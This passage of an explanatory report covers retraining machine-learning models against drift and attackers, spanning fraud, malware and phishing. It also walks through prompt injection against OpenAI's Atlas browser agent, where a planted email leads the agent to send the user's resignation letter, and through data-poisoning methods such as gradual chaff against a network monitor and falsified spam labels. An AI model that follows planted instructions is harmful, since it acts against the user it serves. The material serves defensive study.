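|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error-triggered | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN-triggered | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error-triggered policy wasted 66% to 77% of its retrainings before the rule changed. The model's normal error rate was about 24% and the threshold was 27%, so random runs of mistakes could trigger retraining. When releases were fast, the policy used all its retrainings before the change and had none left to respond to it.

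ADWIN had the opposite problem, using only 30% of its retraining budget on the gradual streams. In those streams, the new rule replaced the old one over 1,000 examples, so the error rate rose too slowly for a clear contrast between older and newer results. The schedule wasted about half its retrainings before the change but always had the other half for afterwards. If one retraining came too early and the model learned a mixture of the old and new rules, another soon followed.

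In the recurring streams, the rule switched back and forth every 1,000 examples. An alarm tended to go off soon after each switch, while a schedule could match the switches only by luck. The error-triggered policy led by 4.1 points in these streams, but that could be due to chance (p = 0.14 after correction for multiple comparisons). The schedule led by roughly 9 to 16 points under abrupt and gradual change, and those leads were statistically significant.

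A strict limit on retrainings makes false alarms look especially bad. A bank that can retrain every night won't run out of retrainings, so a false alarm does it little harm. It could also retrain on a schedule and add an extra retraining after an alarm, but Dasari did not test this combination.

Slow releases affected the policies differently. If a release takes R steps and only one retraining can run at a time, a schedule set to retrain every P steps can start a new run only every P × ⌈R/P⌉ steps, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With the 520-step releases described earlier, the schedule still used 83% of its budget on average and the error-triggered policy used 77%, but ADWIN used only 23%. ADWIN raised few alarms, and releases already under way blocked some of them.

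When releases were slow, the error-triggered policy's accuracy after an abrupt change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the delays mostly blocked retrainings triggered by false alarms, which left some budget for later. A team that tested the policy only in a slow pipeline might conclude that it worked well, then find that it did worse in a faster one.

### Updating the model after every example

Dasari also found that the choice of policy hardly mattered if the model made an incremental update after every example. Across all three policies and never retraining, accuracy after the change ranged from 77.1% to 77.4% on the artificial data, from 95.7% to 96.2% for network intrusion, and from 70.2% to 71.5% for loan default. None of the 54 comparisons between policies showed a meaningful difference, whereas 44 of 54 did with frozen models. Dasari counted a difference as meaningful if it was more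 than two percentage points and had a sufficiently large standardised effect.

Release time made no difference either. When the total time to train and deploy rose from 3 steps to 2,050, the accuracy of periodic retraining went from 77.0% to 77.2%. By the time a full retraining finished, incremental updates had already adapted the model. "Never retraining" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the baseline, since incremental updates changed its weights 10,000 times, compared with at most 20 times for a frozen model.

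The bank could not expect the same result. Dasari's labels arrived immediately, but with a seven-day delay, an incremental update cannot use the first gift-card fraud until a week after it happens. Dasari's model was also linear, and a neural network might respond differently to thousands of small updates. The study is a preprint by a single author, and its results on real data come from only three stream configurations per dataset. Its explanations of why the alarms failed seem more likely to apply to other systems than its exact percentages.

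Dasari also screened card-fraud data but left it out of the main comparison. The IEEE-CIS dataset has about 590,000 transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Between its earlier and later halves, 190 of 428 features shifted significantly, but the fraud model did not consistently get worse. Many operators would retrain after seeing 190 features change, but here they would probably have gained little. But this kind of test might not detect a fraud as small as the gift-card scheme, so the result does not mean that fraud models can safely go without retraining.

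ADWIN did badly on the same data. In 51 of 54 configurations, it used its whole budget on false alarms before the change was supposed to happen. Dasari attributes this to the rarity of fraud, which made the sequence of errors very volatile.

Dasari screened five datasets and kept only the two where an old model clearly lost accuracy. IEEE-CIS was among the three that failed. The gains in the tables therefore apply to cases where retraining is needed, and they do not show how often it is needed.

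### Malware detection over months and years

Malware detection is a better test of retraining against attackers, because malware authors rewrite their programs to get past detectors and researchers can share large collections of files with known dates. Early results often looked better than they should have. If researchers split a collection at random, a detector can be trained on programs from December and tested on programs from the previous January, so its training data may already include later variants of the malware in the test. TESSERACT, a 2019 study using Android apps from 2014 to 2016, argued for training on older apps and testing on newer ones, which reveals the loss of accuracy over time that random splits hide.

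Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) cover a much longer period in *LAMDA*, with over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained several detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The table shows the results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when a detector catches most malware and raises few false alarms.

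| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The result in the first row is somewhat inflated, as it would be with a random split, because the test apps from the end of 2013 are older than the training apps from 2014. In the other rows, the detector missed more than half of all malware but raised fewer false alarms than before, so an operator who watched only false alarms would have thought it was improving.

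The F1 scores for the last few years exaggerate the decline. LAMDA contains only 794 malware samples from 2024 and 23 from 2025. If a detector caught all 23 but wrongly flagged 1.3% of 50,000 harmless apps, it would raise 650 false alarms and have an F1 score of about 7%. The share of malware missed does not depend on the ratio of malware to harmless apps, so it is better evidence of decay, although 23 samples are too few to measure it well.

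The decline was also uneven. Performance dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again in 2024. A model's age is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy, which is a reason not to rely on a formula that assumes steady decay when attackers are involved.

A model's accuracy can decline only slightly over a few months. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on 52 weeks of files, mostly Windows programs, and tested it on files from the next 12 weeks. The detector caught 94.5% of the malware while flagging 1% of the harmless files. Retraining every three months might be enough for ordinary malware.

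The same detector did worse on new and evasive malware. Joyce and colleagues measured the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The detector scored above 0.99 on the full test set, 0.90 on 2,709 files from malware families absent from the training data, and 0.57 on 6,315 files that no antivirus product had detected at first. The score falls when malware is rarer, which explains part of the drop from the full test set, where half the files were malicious. Rarity does not explain why the detector scored lower on the evasive files than on the new families, because evasive files made up a larger share of their test set than new-family files did of theirs.

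Age does not explain the evasive files either. Joyce and colleagues took them from all 64 weeks of the collection, including the 52 weeks that supplied the training data. A detector trained on other files from the same weeks still detected them poorly, so retraining more often would probably not have been enough. The detector would have needed either these files, correctly labeled, in its training data or better features.

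Correct labels for such files arrive late. Joyce and colleagues took their labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products, and waited at least 90 days after a file first appeared before collecting its final results. On the first day, no product flagged any of the evasive files. A company that retrained immediately on those verdicts would have trained its next model to let the files through, just as the bank does when it records an unreported fraud as genuine. Verdicts can also change in the other direction. When Haque and colleagues rechecked the malware samples from 2017, 5.2% no longer counted as malicious.

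### Retraining with fewer labels

Much of the research on retraining is about how to manage with fewer labels, because malware analysts can label only a small share of new files by hand. *CITADEL* (2025) describes a method that combines active learning with training on unlabelled files. On APIGraph, a set of Android apps from 2012 to 2018, it reached an F1 score of 90.2% with a labelling budget of 50 and 93.5%, about three points higher, with a budget of 400.

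On LAMDA, the same method scored 77.6% with a budget of 400, compared with 47.2% for the frozen detector on apps from 2018 onwards. These figures come from different experiments, so the 30-point gap only roughly indicates what updating can recover. On another Android dataset, MaMaDroid, the method scored 44.9%. Methods for handling drift often do much better on one dataset than another. Haque and colleagues tested one called CADE, which scored 89.0% on APIGraph and 44.1% on LAMDA.

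A model can also supply some of the labels itself. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) combined this with active learning for Windows and Android malware. In each round, analysts label a small number of selected files, and the researchers retrain the detector on them. The detector then assigns pseudo-labels to the remaining files it is confident about, marking those that score above one threshold as malicious and those below another as harmless. The researchers then retrain it again on both kinds of label. The best combinations needed up to 90% less manual labelling than full retraining, with comparable performance.

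Minnei and colleagues point out that wrong pseudo-labels can reinforce a model's mistakes. The order of the steps reduces this risk, because a detector that has already learned from some of the new files should mislabel fewer of the rest. The gift-card fraud would still be difficult, because the January model gives each of those purchases a 99.8% probability of being genuine. Unless investigators happened to check some of them first, the bank would add the frauds to the training data as genuine purchases.

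The method for selecting which examples people label therefore matters. Several of the eight methods that Minnei and colleagues compare favour examples the model is uncertain about, so they are also likely to miss the gift-card frauds described earlier. Another method, CoreSet, picks the examples that differ most from those already in the set, which could help with a new kind of payment but not with frauds that closely resemble honest purchases.

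### Losing old patterns

Retraining can also make a model worse at things it used to do well. Suppose the bank trains each version on the last 90 days of payments. A fraud that appears every December will have dropped out of the training data by the following summer, so the next December's model will have to relearn it from new victims' payments. Attackers may also be able to reuse an old trick by waiting until it has dropped out of the training data.

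A short window also discards knowledge that is still correct. On Dasari's loan data, a model updated only incrementally was 71.5% accurate, while one that was also fully retrained from time to time was 70.2% accurate. Dasari explains that each full retraining started over from a small set of recent loans, so the model briefly lost what it had learned from earlier ones.

Keeping all the old data can do harm when P(y|x) has changed. In the earlier example, where fraud rates on new and known devices swapped between January and March, a model trained equally on both months would learn a rate of 6% for each group. It could not tell the groups apart, even though their rates differ fivefold in either month alone. Old data still help when they cover situations that may come back. Minnei and colleagues kept their full history because it was small enough to manage, but they suggest a sliding window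 for long-running systems.

### Training from scratch or fine-tuning

An operator can train each version from scratch or fine-tune the previous version by continuing to train its weights. Fine-tuning usually takes less compute because the existing weights already encode most of what the model needs. But if the operator fine-tunes only on new examples, nothing in the training penalises errors on old ones, and the model may lose earlier skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

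Haque and colleagues compared three ways of updating a neural network year by year on LAMDA. The first fine-tuned it on the newest year alone. The second also replayed older examples from a buffer of 200 per year. The third trained from scratch on all the data so far. The table shows the average F1 score across the yearly test sets after training up to a given year.

| Trained up to | Fine-tuned on newest year | Fine-tuned with replay | From scratch on all years |
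|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 59.4% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| 2018 | 76.6% | 75.9% | 76.6% |
| 2022 | 75.9% | 77.0% | 85.0% |
| 2024 | 82.5% | 84.8% | 87.9% |
| 2025 | 72.7% | 80.6% | 88.5% |

For the first several years, training from scratch had little or no advantage over fine-tuning. By 2025 it was almost 16 points ahead on the newest year, and fine-tuning with the small store of old examples closed about half of that gap. Fine-tuning lost nearly ten points in the final year alone. The 2025 data contained only 23 malware samples, so the network was learning almost entirely from harmless apps. A bank could have the same problem if it fine-tuned its model on data from a month when it had already blocked most fraud.

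These averages include years the model had already trained on, so they do not measure how well it would detect next year's malware. The scores of all three methods gradually declined on future years. Training on the whole history protects against forgetting, but that history contains no examples of malware written later.

Forgetting was much worse when the network had to sort malware into 154 families than when it only had to separate malware from harmless apps. After training on data up to 2024, the network trained from scratch had an average F1 score of 81.8%, compared with 13.3% for fine-tuning on the newest year and 12.5% for replay. Each year's data contained only some of the families, and the network mostly lost the ability to recognise the others.

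The experiment does not show whether starting from fresh weights helps by itself, because the version trained from scratch also had far more data. A fair comparison would fine-tune the previous version on all the same data. For a linear model like Dasari's, the starting weights should make little difference if training continues long enough on the same examples, because there is normally a single best solution. A neural network can end up with different weights depending on where it starts.

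Training on all past data also takes more computation each year. If every year brings the same amount of data, retraining from scratch each year for 12 years means processing 78 years' worth of data in total, compared with 12 for fine-tuning on each new year. An operator without the computing capacity for that can keep a sample of old examples, or train separate models on old and new data and combine their scores, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues did with delayed and fresh fraud labels. Whichever method the bank uses, it can keep a file of past frauds and test every candidate model on it before release to check whether the model still detects them.

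## Attacks that end before the model is updated

Retraining can only stop fraud that happens after the new version goes live. Let A be the length of an attack and W the response time, both counted from the first fraudulent payment. If the attack has constant intensity, the largest share of it that retraining can stop is

max(0, A − W) / A

Suppose criminals spend three hours running stolen card numbers through a shop's payment page, and the bank's response time is eight days, the earlier average for daily retraining. The attack ends long before the new model exists, so retraining stops none of it. Cutting the response time to one day, or even four hours, would not help. Retraining would stop some of the payments only if the response time were under three hours.

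If the gift-card fraudsters carry on for 60 days, the same bank can stop up to 52/60 of the fraud, or 87%. If it needs 100 labelled examples and so takes 14 days to update its model, it can stop up to 77%.

| Attack | Length | Response in 1 hour | Response in 1 day | Response in 8 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing site | 10 minutes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Burst of card testing | 3 hours | 67% | 0% | 0% |
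| Phishing campaign | 21 hours | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Gift-card scheme | 60 days | Almost 100% | 98% | 87% |

The two phishing lengths come from published measurements, and the other two are invented. All the percentages are upper limits, reached only if the new model catches everything. If it catches 80% of gift-card frauds, the 87% falls to 69%.

When an attack is shorter than the response time, retraining protects only against reuse of the same method. Suppose the criminals repeat their three-hour burst once a month for ten months. The bank misses the first burst, but a model trained on it could stop the other nine. If the criminals change their method enough each month, retraining stops none of the bursts. The value of retraining therefore depends on how long attackers keep using a method, which can be much longer than any single attack.

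### How long phishing attacks last

In phishing, a fake website imitates a real company to collect passwords or card details. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) followed attacks on customers of one large financial company from October 2018 to September 2019. Many of the fake pages loaded images from the company's own servers or sent victims on to its real website, so the company's logs recorded the visits. This method covered about 39% of the known phishing hostnames aimed at the company.

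The average campaign lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Anti-phishing organisations detected it nearly nine hours after the first visit, and by then about 63% of the victims had visited. If victims had arrived at a steady rate, 59% of them would have visited after detection, instead of about 37%. The formula therefore overestimates how well the defender does when an attack is most intense at the start.

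Attacks kept working after detection because warnings took time to reach people's browsers. One hour after detection, they were about 72% as effective as before. This fell to 44% after two hours and less than 10% after seven.

More recently, Google (2024) reported much shorter lifetimes, with most unsafe sites existing for less than 10 minutes. Google's Safe Browsing service warns people who are about to open a dangerous website. Chrome used to check each address against a list stored on the user's device and updated every 30 to 60 minutes, so many unsafe sites appeared and disappeared between updates. Chrome therefore began checking addresses in real time against a list on Google's servers. Google expected this to block 25% more phishing, according to the announcement reproduced in beSpacific's *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*.

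A year later, Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025) wrote in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* that the average malicious site lasts no more than 10 minutes. This is different from a claim about the majority of sites, since a few sites that survive for months would raise the average a great deal. Google doesn't explain in either post how it measured the figure, so it is best treated as a rough indication that many sites are very short-lived.

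Other studies measure different intervals. *INFERMAL* (2025) measured how long it took for domains that attackers had registered for phishing to be suspended after their sites appeared on a blocklist. The average was 61 minutes, and the longest case took nearly 18 hours. The researchers reported another 768 domains to the companies that had registered them, and those stayed up for 70 minutes on average. The reports therefore made little difference, possibly because the companies already subscribed to lists of abusive sites. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found a median of 16.3 days between the registration of a phishing domain and its detection, but a domain may sit unused for part of that time.

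| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oest and colleagues | First victim's visit | Last victim's visit | 21 hours on average |
| Google | Site appears | Site disappears | Under 10 minutes for most sites |
| *INFERMAL* | Blocklisting | Suspension of the domain | 61 minutes on average |
| *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* | Registration | Detection | 16.3 days (median) |

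By any of the first three measures, a model retrained once a day would usually be updated too late to catch the site that supplied its new examples. The update could still help against later sites, because phishers buy ready-made kits and can install the same kit at one address after another. A blocklist entry is useless once the address changes, but a classifier trained on the kit's pages may recognise the next copy.

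Victims were also concentrated in a few campaigns, with the largest 10% of attacks accounting for 89% of victims in the data of Oest and colleagues. Some campaigns stayed online for as long as nine months, which left plenty of time to retrain against them. They survived because they hid well from phishing detection systems, so responding faster would have helped only after someone had found them.

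Defenders also have some time after a victim hands over a password. At least 7.4% of the identifiable visitors later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.2 days after the visit. In the meantime, the financial company could use its logs to find the accounts at risk, and it secured tens of thousands this way. However, some fraudulent transactions came within an hour of the visit, and attackers who learned of this defence would have reason to act faster.

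### Card testing at Stripe

Criminals who buy stolen card numbers do not know which ones still work. In card testing, they use software to try the numbers in bulk, often with very small payments, and then use or resell the ones that work. Stripe described a wave of these attacks that took place between February and August 2022. At the peak, its fraud model, Radar, blocked more than 20 million attempts a day.

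The attacks did damage quickly. A shop pays network fees on every transaction, and Stripe warns that card testing can bankrupt a small merchant within a few hours. Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* also explains that many declined payments can make a business look risky to the banks that issue cards, which may then decline more payments from its honest customers even after the testing stops.

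Stripe's engineers improved the flow of data into Radar and cut the time to launch an upgraded model from a day or two to within an hour. With the old delay, a three-hour burst would end before the upgraded model launched. The shorter delay could allow the model to stop up to two-thirds of the burst if the hour is counted from the first test payment, but Stripe does not specify the starting point.

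Labels for card testing were also hard to get, because card networks provide none and cardholders are less likely to notice and report tiny payments. Stripe developed its own way of labelling the transactions and used those labels to train a model specifically for card testing. It also added dozens of rate limiters, which cap how many requests its systems will process in a short period. The limiters blocked nearly 40 million card-testing transactions that year.

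According to Stripe, these changes together halved the number of attacks that got through, without increasing the rate at which it mistook honest payments for fraud. Stripe was describing its own product, and its figures do not separate the benefit of faster releases from that of the new labels, the new model or the rate limiters. They still suggest that retraining can help against quick attacks when the operator can label the data itself.

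Access to recent data can also speed up the response to an attack. McMurray's later report, *Why employees of fintech Stripe "lurk in the internet's sketchier chat groups"*, quotes Stripe's annual letter for 2025, which describes models with access to data as recent as 100 milliseconds old. A model with fixed weights can use such data to react to a sudden burst of payments, as the January model might, but it would still miss an attack that its existing features don't reflect.

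### Why attackers can move faster

A criminal who submits a payment learns within seconds whether it went through. The bank may need a week to learn whether it was right to accept it. If the criminal tries one new variant an hour, he can try 168 in a seven-day label delay. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance of getting past the model. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^168 = 82%

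The criminal needs to find only one variant that the bank fails to block, and can then repeat it. But the variants are rarely independent. If they all share a feature that the model detects, 168 attempts may be no more likely to succeed than one.

Attempts are also cheap and easy to automate. Nearly half the phishing domains in *INFERMAL* cost $2 or less to register. Registrars that let customers create accounts or register domains through software had about five times as many malicious registrations, after controlling for the other factors in the statistical model. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that attackers like to replace lost domains in bulk. Faster suspension seemed to have little effect on which registrars attackers chose, perhaps because a phishing site can collect valuable passwords quickly.

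Defenders can reduce these advantages by making attempts harder or the responses less informative. American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam* mentions tools that let merchants adjust the messages sent back after a card authorisation. A vaguer message gives a card tester less to learn from, but it may also keep an honest customer from finding out that their card has expired.

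To make much money, criminals also have to get many fraudulent payments accepted, which gives the bank more examples to notice. Attackers therefore have a larger advantage when a single success is worth a lot than when they need thousands.

### Whether AI has shortened the attackers' cycle

Many companies that fight payment fraud report that AI has made attackers faster. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) describes AI as "compressing the fraud cycle" for both attackers and defenders, because both can automate their work. In American Banker's *Visa sounds the alarm on AI fraud* (2026), a Visa official says that fraudsters can test and refine their tactics in "near real time", and that static rules struggle to keep up.

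Visa reports a change in timing only for ransomware, where criminals lock an organisation's files and demand money to release them. Some of these attacks reportedly now take minutes instead of days. Visa gives no comparable figure for payment fraud and does not explain how it measured the ransomware times.

Evidence on card testing is mixed. Merchant Risk Council's *Using AI to Combat Rising Card Testing* (2025), a summary of a presentation by Sony and Stripe, reports that attacks have become more sophisticated, AI-driven and distributed. It also cites a hundredfold increase since 2019, but Stripe had already given that figure in its account of the 2022 wave, so it is weak evidence about what AI tools changed later. McMurray's article reports that attempts to identify valid cards through Stripe fell by almost 80% over two years.

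Visa's own figures suggest that defences were still working in the second half of 2025. It blocked 13% more enumeration attacks, its term for automated attempts to find valid card details, while losses from enumeration fell by 16% compared with a year earlier. In the same six months, it identified nearly $1 billion in attempted scams, in which criminals persuade people to make payments themselves. Visa interprets this as attackers moving from well-defended systems to people. A scam payment may come from the customer's usual device, so a model trained to recognise stolen cards may have few signs of fraud to detect.

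AI has plausibly shortened the time attackers need to produce a new variant, but these sources do not measure by how much. A useful measurement would compare the time from a block to the attackers' next successful variant before and after they had AI tools. Without it, a bank can't tell whether a response time that worked in 2024 is still short enough.

### Faster defences around a fixed model

Operators can respond to an attack before a new model is ready. Tax and colleagues describe a system that combines the model's score with rules written by investigators to decide whether to approve a request, block it, require more verification or send it to a person. Staff can change most of these parts in minutes or hours without changing the model's weights.

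If such a defence starts at time F and stops a share b of the attack from then on, it stops

b × max(0, A − F) / A

of the whole. A rate limit that starts 20 minutes into a three-hour burst and blocks 90% of the remaining attempts stops 0.9 × 160/180, or 80%. The eight-day retraining loop stops none.

| Defence | What it needs in order to work | Who suffers from false positives | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
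| Blocklist | A confirmed bad site, card or device | Owners of wrongly listed items | Adding and removing entries |
| Hand-written rule | A pattern that an investigator can describe | Every honest customer who fits it | Reviewing and deleting old rules |
| Lower threshold | Scores that are higher for fraud | Honest customers with middling scores | Resetting it after each release |
| Rate limit | An attack that depends on volume | Honest users during busy periods | Adjusting limits to normal traffic |
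| Extra identity check | A check that attackers can't easily pass | Honest customers who give up | Running the check and helping people who fail it |
| Small extra classifier | Some labelled examples of the new attack | Honest customers who resemble those examples | Testing and monitoring another model |

Blocklists can work quickly, but their quality depends on whoever supplies the entries. In September 2012, Google temporarily removed an outside phishing feed from Safe Browsing over concerns that it produced too many false positives. Keeping a list current also takes infrastructure. Real-time checks in Chrome add some delay, so the browser first looks for recent results stored on the device. If the server doesn't respond, Chrome goes back to the older method. To avoid giving Google a record of people's browsing, Chrome sends encrypted fragments of each address code through a server run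 by another company. The standard check can warn only about sites Google has already identified.

A hand-written rule can cover many addresses or cards at once. To stop the gift-card scheme, the bank could block all gift-card purchases from new devices. Based on March's figures, that would stop 520 frauds a month but also 9,980 honest purchases, about 19 for each fraud. At $80 each, the frauds it stops are worth $41,600, so the rule saves the bank money only if blocking an honest purchase costs it less than about $4.

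Lowering the model's general threshold would be even worse. The January model gives these purchases a 0.2% chance of fraud, roughly the average for all payments, so a threshold low enough to block them could also block a large share of the bank's legitimate payments. Lowering the threshold works better when the model already ranks the new fraud fairly high, but not quite high enough to block.

An identity check usually costs less than a block because honest customers can still complete their purchases. Suppose the bank asks for extra proof of identity on the same gift-card purchases, all the thieves fail, and one honest customer in 20 gives up. The bank loses 499 honest purchases instead of the 9,980 it would lose with a block, and the check saves money as long as each lost purchase costs less than about $83. If thieves learn to pass the check, the bank still loses honest purchases but no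 longer prevents the thefts.

Checks can also make an attack harder to start. In *INFERMAL*, registrars that verified a customer's email address or phone number before a purchase had about 70% fewer malicious registrations, again allowing for other factors. The estimate may partly reflect other differences between registrars that verify customers and those that don't.

Rate limits work without judging whether a particular payment is fraudulent. A card tester who can try 100 numbers a minute gets 18,000 attempts in three hours, while a limit of one a minute cuts that to 180. But a limit on each internet address does little if he spreads his attempts over thousands of addresses, and a popular concert can bring a shop a burst of honest payments that looks much like an attack. Stripe warns in its documentation that filters based on a single sign, such as the internet address, are usually not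 enough, and suggests combining defences. For example, a shop could let the first payment from an address through and require a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software, for later ones.

A small classifier may be more selective than a rule. The bank could train one on confirmed gift-card frauds and use it only for gift-card purchases, without changing the main model. But it is hard to know how many honest customers the classifier would block. If the bank tests it on 100 honest purchases and it flags none, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would be about 300 honest customers a month. The bank can solve this fairly easily by testing on more honest purchases, but if it has only a few known frauds, it will also be unsure how many new ones the classifier would catch.

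Bawa and colleagues describe a different kind of extra model, a language model called Gemini Nano that runs on the user's device. When a page shows certain signs of a tech support scam, Chrome gives its contents to Gemini Nano, which extracts information such as the page's apparent purpose. Safe Browsing uses that information to decide whether to show a warning. Because the check happens when the user opens the page, it can work on a site that Google has never examined. Google runs the model sparingly to save computing power and was still studying whether text on a page could manipulate it.

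This defence keeps weights fixed during use, as the retraining reply requires, but it is fast because it uses a more general model that can interpret unfamiliar pages. Some of the work of coping with novelty therefore moves from the retraining loop into that model, which doesn't happen with a blocklist or a rate limit.

Fast defences also accumulate. Each rule made sense when an investigator wrote it, but customers change, and an old rule may eventually block mostly honest people. Since blocked payments produce few labels, the bank might not notice. Retraining can teach the main model to recognise the fraud more precisely, and the bank can then try removing the rule for a small share of payments.

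### Prompt injection against browser agents

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as opening web pages or sending emails. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of its user's request. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, has an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf, so a successful attacker could do many of the things the user can.

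OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a retraining loop that starts before outside attackers do. OpenAI trained a language model to act as an attacker, using reinforcement learning to reward successful attacks. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model can then revise the injection and retry several times before settling on a final version.

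OpenAI then trains the agent against these attacks, giving priority to those it fails to resist. Engineers also use the records to improve monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and other safeguards. When they see outsiders using a new technique, they can imitate it in the same loop. After its attacking model discovered a new class of injections, OpenAI had released a version of the agent trained this way to all Atlas users by December 2025.

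This method avoids the label delay that banks face, because the simulator shows almost immediately whether the agent followed the planted instructions. The defender doesn't have to wait for a victim to complain. It also gives the defender a head start. If OpenAI finds an attack D days before outsiders use it, the delay between their first use and the fix falls from W to max(0, W − D). Suppose a fix takes 14 days and outsiders use the attack for seven days. With no head start, retraining stops none of the attack. With a ten-day head start, the fix arrives four days into the attack and can stop up to 43% of it. With 14 days or more, retraining can stop all of it.

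Developers can get a head start only on attacks that their in-house search finds. OpenAI reports that its attacking model found strategies that were absent from its human testing campaign and from outside reports. That model also has the advantage of access to the agent's private reasoning. But outsiders can search too, and they can hide instructions in emails, shared documents, calendar invitations and any web page the agent may read, which are more places than any simulator can cover.

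OpenAI did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update, or the time from discovery to release, so readers cannot work out how much protection the loop added. Even a large improvement could leave a serious problem. If retraining cut an attack's success rate from 10% to 1%, an attacker who reached 10,000 agents would still succeed about 100 times.

Some of those successful attacks would be hard to undo. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a planted email caused it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The user could probably explain that mistake, and a bank can refund a stolen payment, but nobody can make a leaked document confidential again.

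OpenAI acknowledges that prompt injection, which it compares to scams against people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It expects to work on the problem for years and hopes to make attacks steadily more difficult and expensive. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that outside experts call the risk "a feature not a bug" and that OpenAI's admission raises doubts about whether agents can ever operate safely on the open web. These doubts seem reasonable for an agent with broad permissions, since it has to read untrusted text to do its job.

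Other defences limit what an attack can achieve. Fortune (2025) reported in October that OpenAI had systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly, a logged-out mode in which the agent works without the user's credentials, and a Watch Mode that helps keep the user in control on sensitive sites. OpenAI also designs its agents to ask for confirmation before certain important actions, such as buying something or sending an email, and advises users to give narrow instructions.

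Logged-out mode can work on the first day of a new attack because it does not depend on recognising the attack. An agent that isn't logged in to the user's email cannot be tricked into sending a resignation letter from it, but it also cannot do legitimate tasks there, such as writing an out-of-office reply. Confirmation requests let the agent do more, but users who have approved 50 harmless actions may not read the next request carefully.

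## How the retraining loop itself can go wrong

Fraudsters who know that the bank retrains on live payments can make payments meant to change what the next model learns. Planting examples or labels in training data like this is called data poisoning. The retraining loop creates this danger, because inputs sent to a frozen model don't change it. Even without an attacker, the next model can learn the wrong things from misleading feedback or from data that the deployed model has changed.

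### Poisoning a network monitor slowly

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, studied a monitor that watches an internet provider's main links for denial-of-service attacks, in which somebody floods a victim with traffic. The monitor uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a week's traffic. It then splits each new measurement into a part that fits those patterns and a remainder, y_a, and raises an alarm when

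‖y_a‖² > Q

where Q is a threshold. Normal traffic changes over time, so the operator retrains the monitor every week, leaving out anything it flagged.

An attacker who plans to flood one route next week can send harmless extra traffic, or chaff, along it this week. PCA finds the directions in which traffic varies most. If the chaff makes this route vary enough, the retrained monitor treats large swings there as normal, and only a small part of the flood registers as abnormal. One version of the attack adds chaff only when traffic on the attacker's link is already above average, which requires no knowledge of the rest of the network.

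A year earlier, the same group had published figures from a test of the attack on traffic data from Abilene, a network with 12 sites (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*).

| Chaff on the attacked route | Attacks the monitor missed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 4% extra traffic for one week | About 8% |
| 10% extra traffic for one week | 24% |
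| 5% more traffic each week for three weeks | 50% |

The last row is the gradual attack, which the group named Boiling Frog. To see why it works, suppose a simpler monitor flags traffic more than 10% above last week's level, and the attacker raises traffic by 5% a week. The monitor never raises an alarm, yet traffic doubles in about 15 weeks. A frozen monitor that compared traffic with the first week would raise an alarm in the second week of the attack, when the total rise reaches 10.25%. But it would also raise alarms about legitimate growth, which is why the operator retrains.

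The defence in *ANTIDOTE* replaces variance with a measure that a few extreme values cannot move much. For example, if an attacker changes the 98 to 200 in the readings 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, the standard deviation jumps from 1.4 to about 40, but the median absolute deviation (the middle value of the distances from the median) stays at 1. In tests, Rubinstein and colleagues found that moderate amounts of chaff pushed the ordinary monitor towards random guessing, while the robust one held up far better and performed about as well as the ordinary one on clean data. An attacker who controls more than half of the readings can still move the median a long way.

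### Planting false labels

Attackers can also falsify the labels without changing the inputs. Bursztein (2018), who then led anti-abuse research at Google, describes this in *Attacks against machine learning*. Gmail lets users report messages as spam or not spam, and some of the most advanced spammer groups reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not report how much they shifted the filter.

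One remedy is to cap each account's influence. Suppose honest users send 10,000 reports a day and a spammer's 100 accounts send 1,000 each, giving him 91% of the labels. With a limit of five reports per account, he supplies 500, or less than 5% of the total if few honest users reach the limit. He can get around the limit by acquiring more accounts, and Bursztein blames the wide use of such limits for much of the black market in accounts.

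A card thief can add misleading labels to the training data without reporting anything, because the bank records a payment as genuine if nobody complains. Suppose one shop normally sells ten gift cards a month to customers on new devices, and thieves add 30 fraudulent purchases, so 75% of these sales are fraud. If the thieves also buy 200 cards with their own money, the fraud rate in the training data falls to 12.5%. They can still spend those 200 cards, so the poisoning costs them little. The extra purchases would be a tiny share of the bank's payments but most of the examples from that shop.

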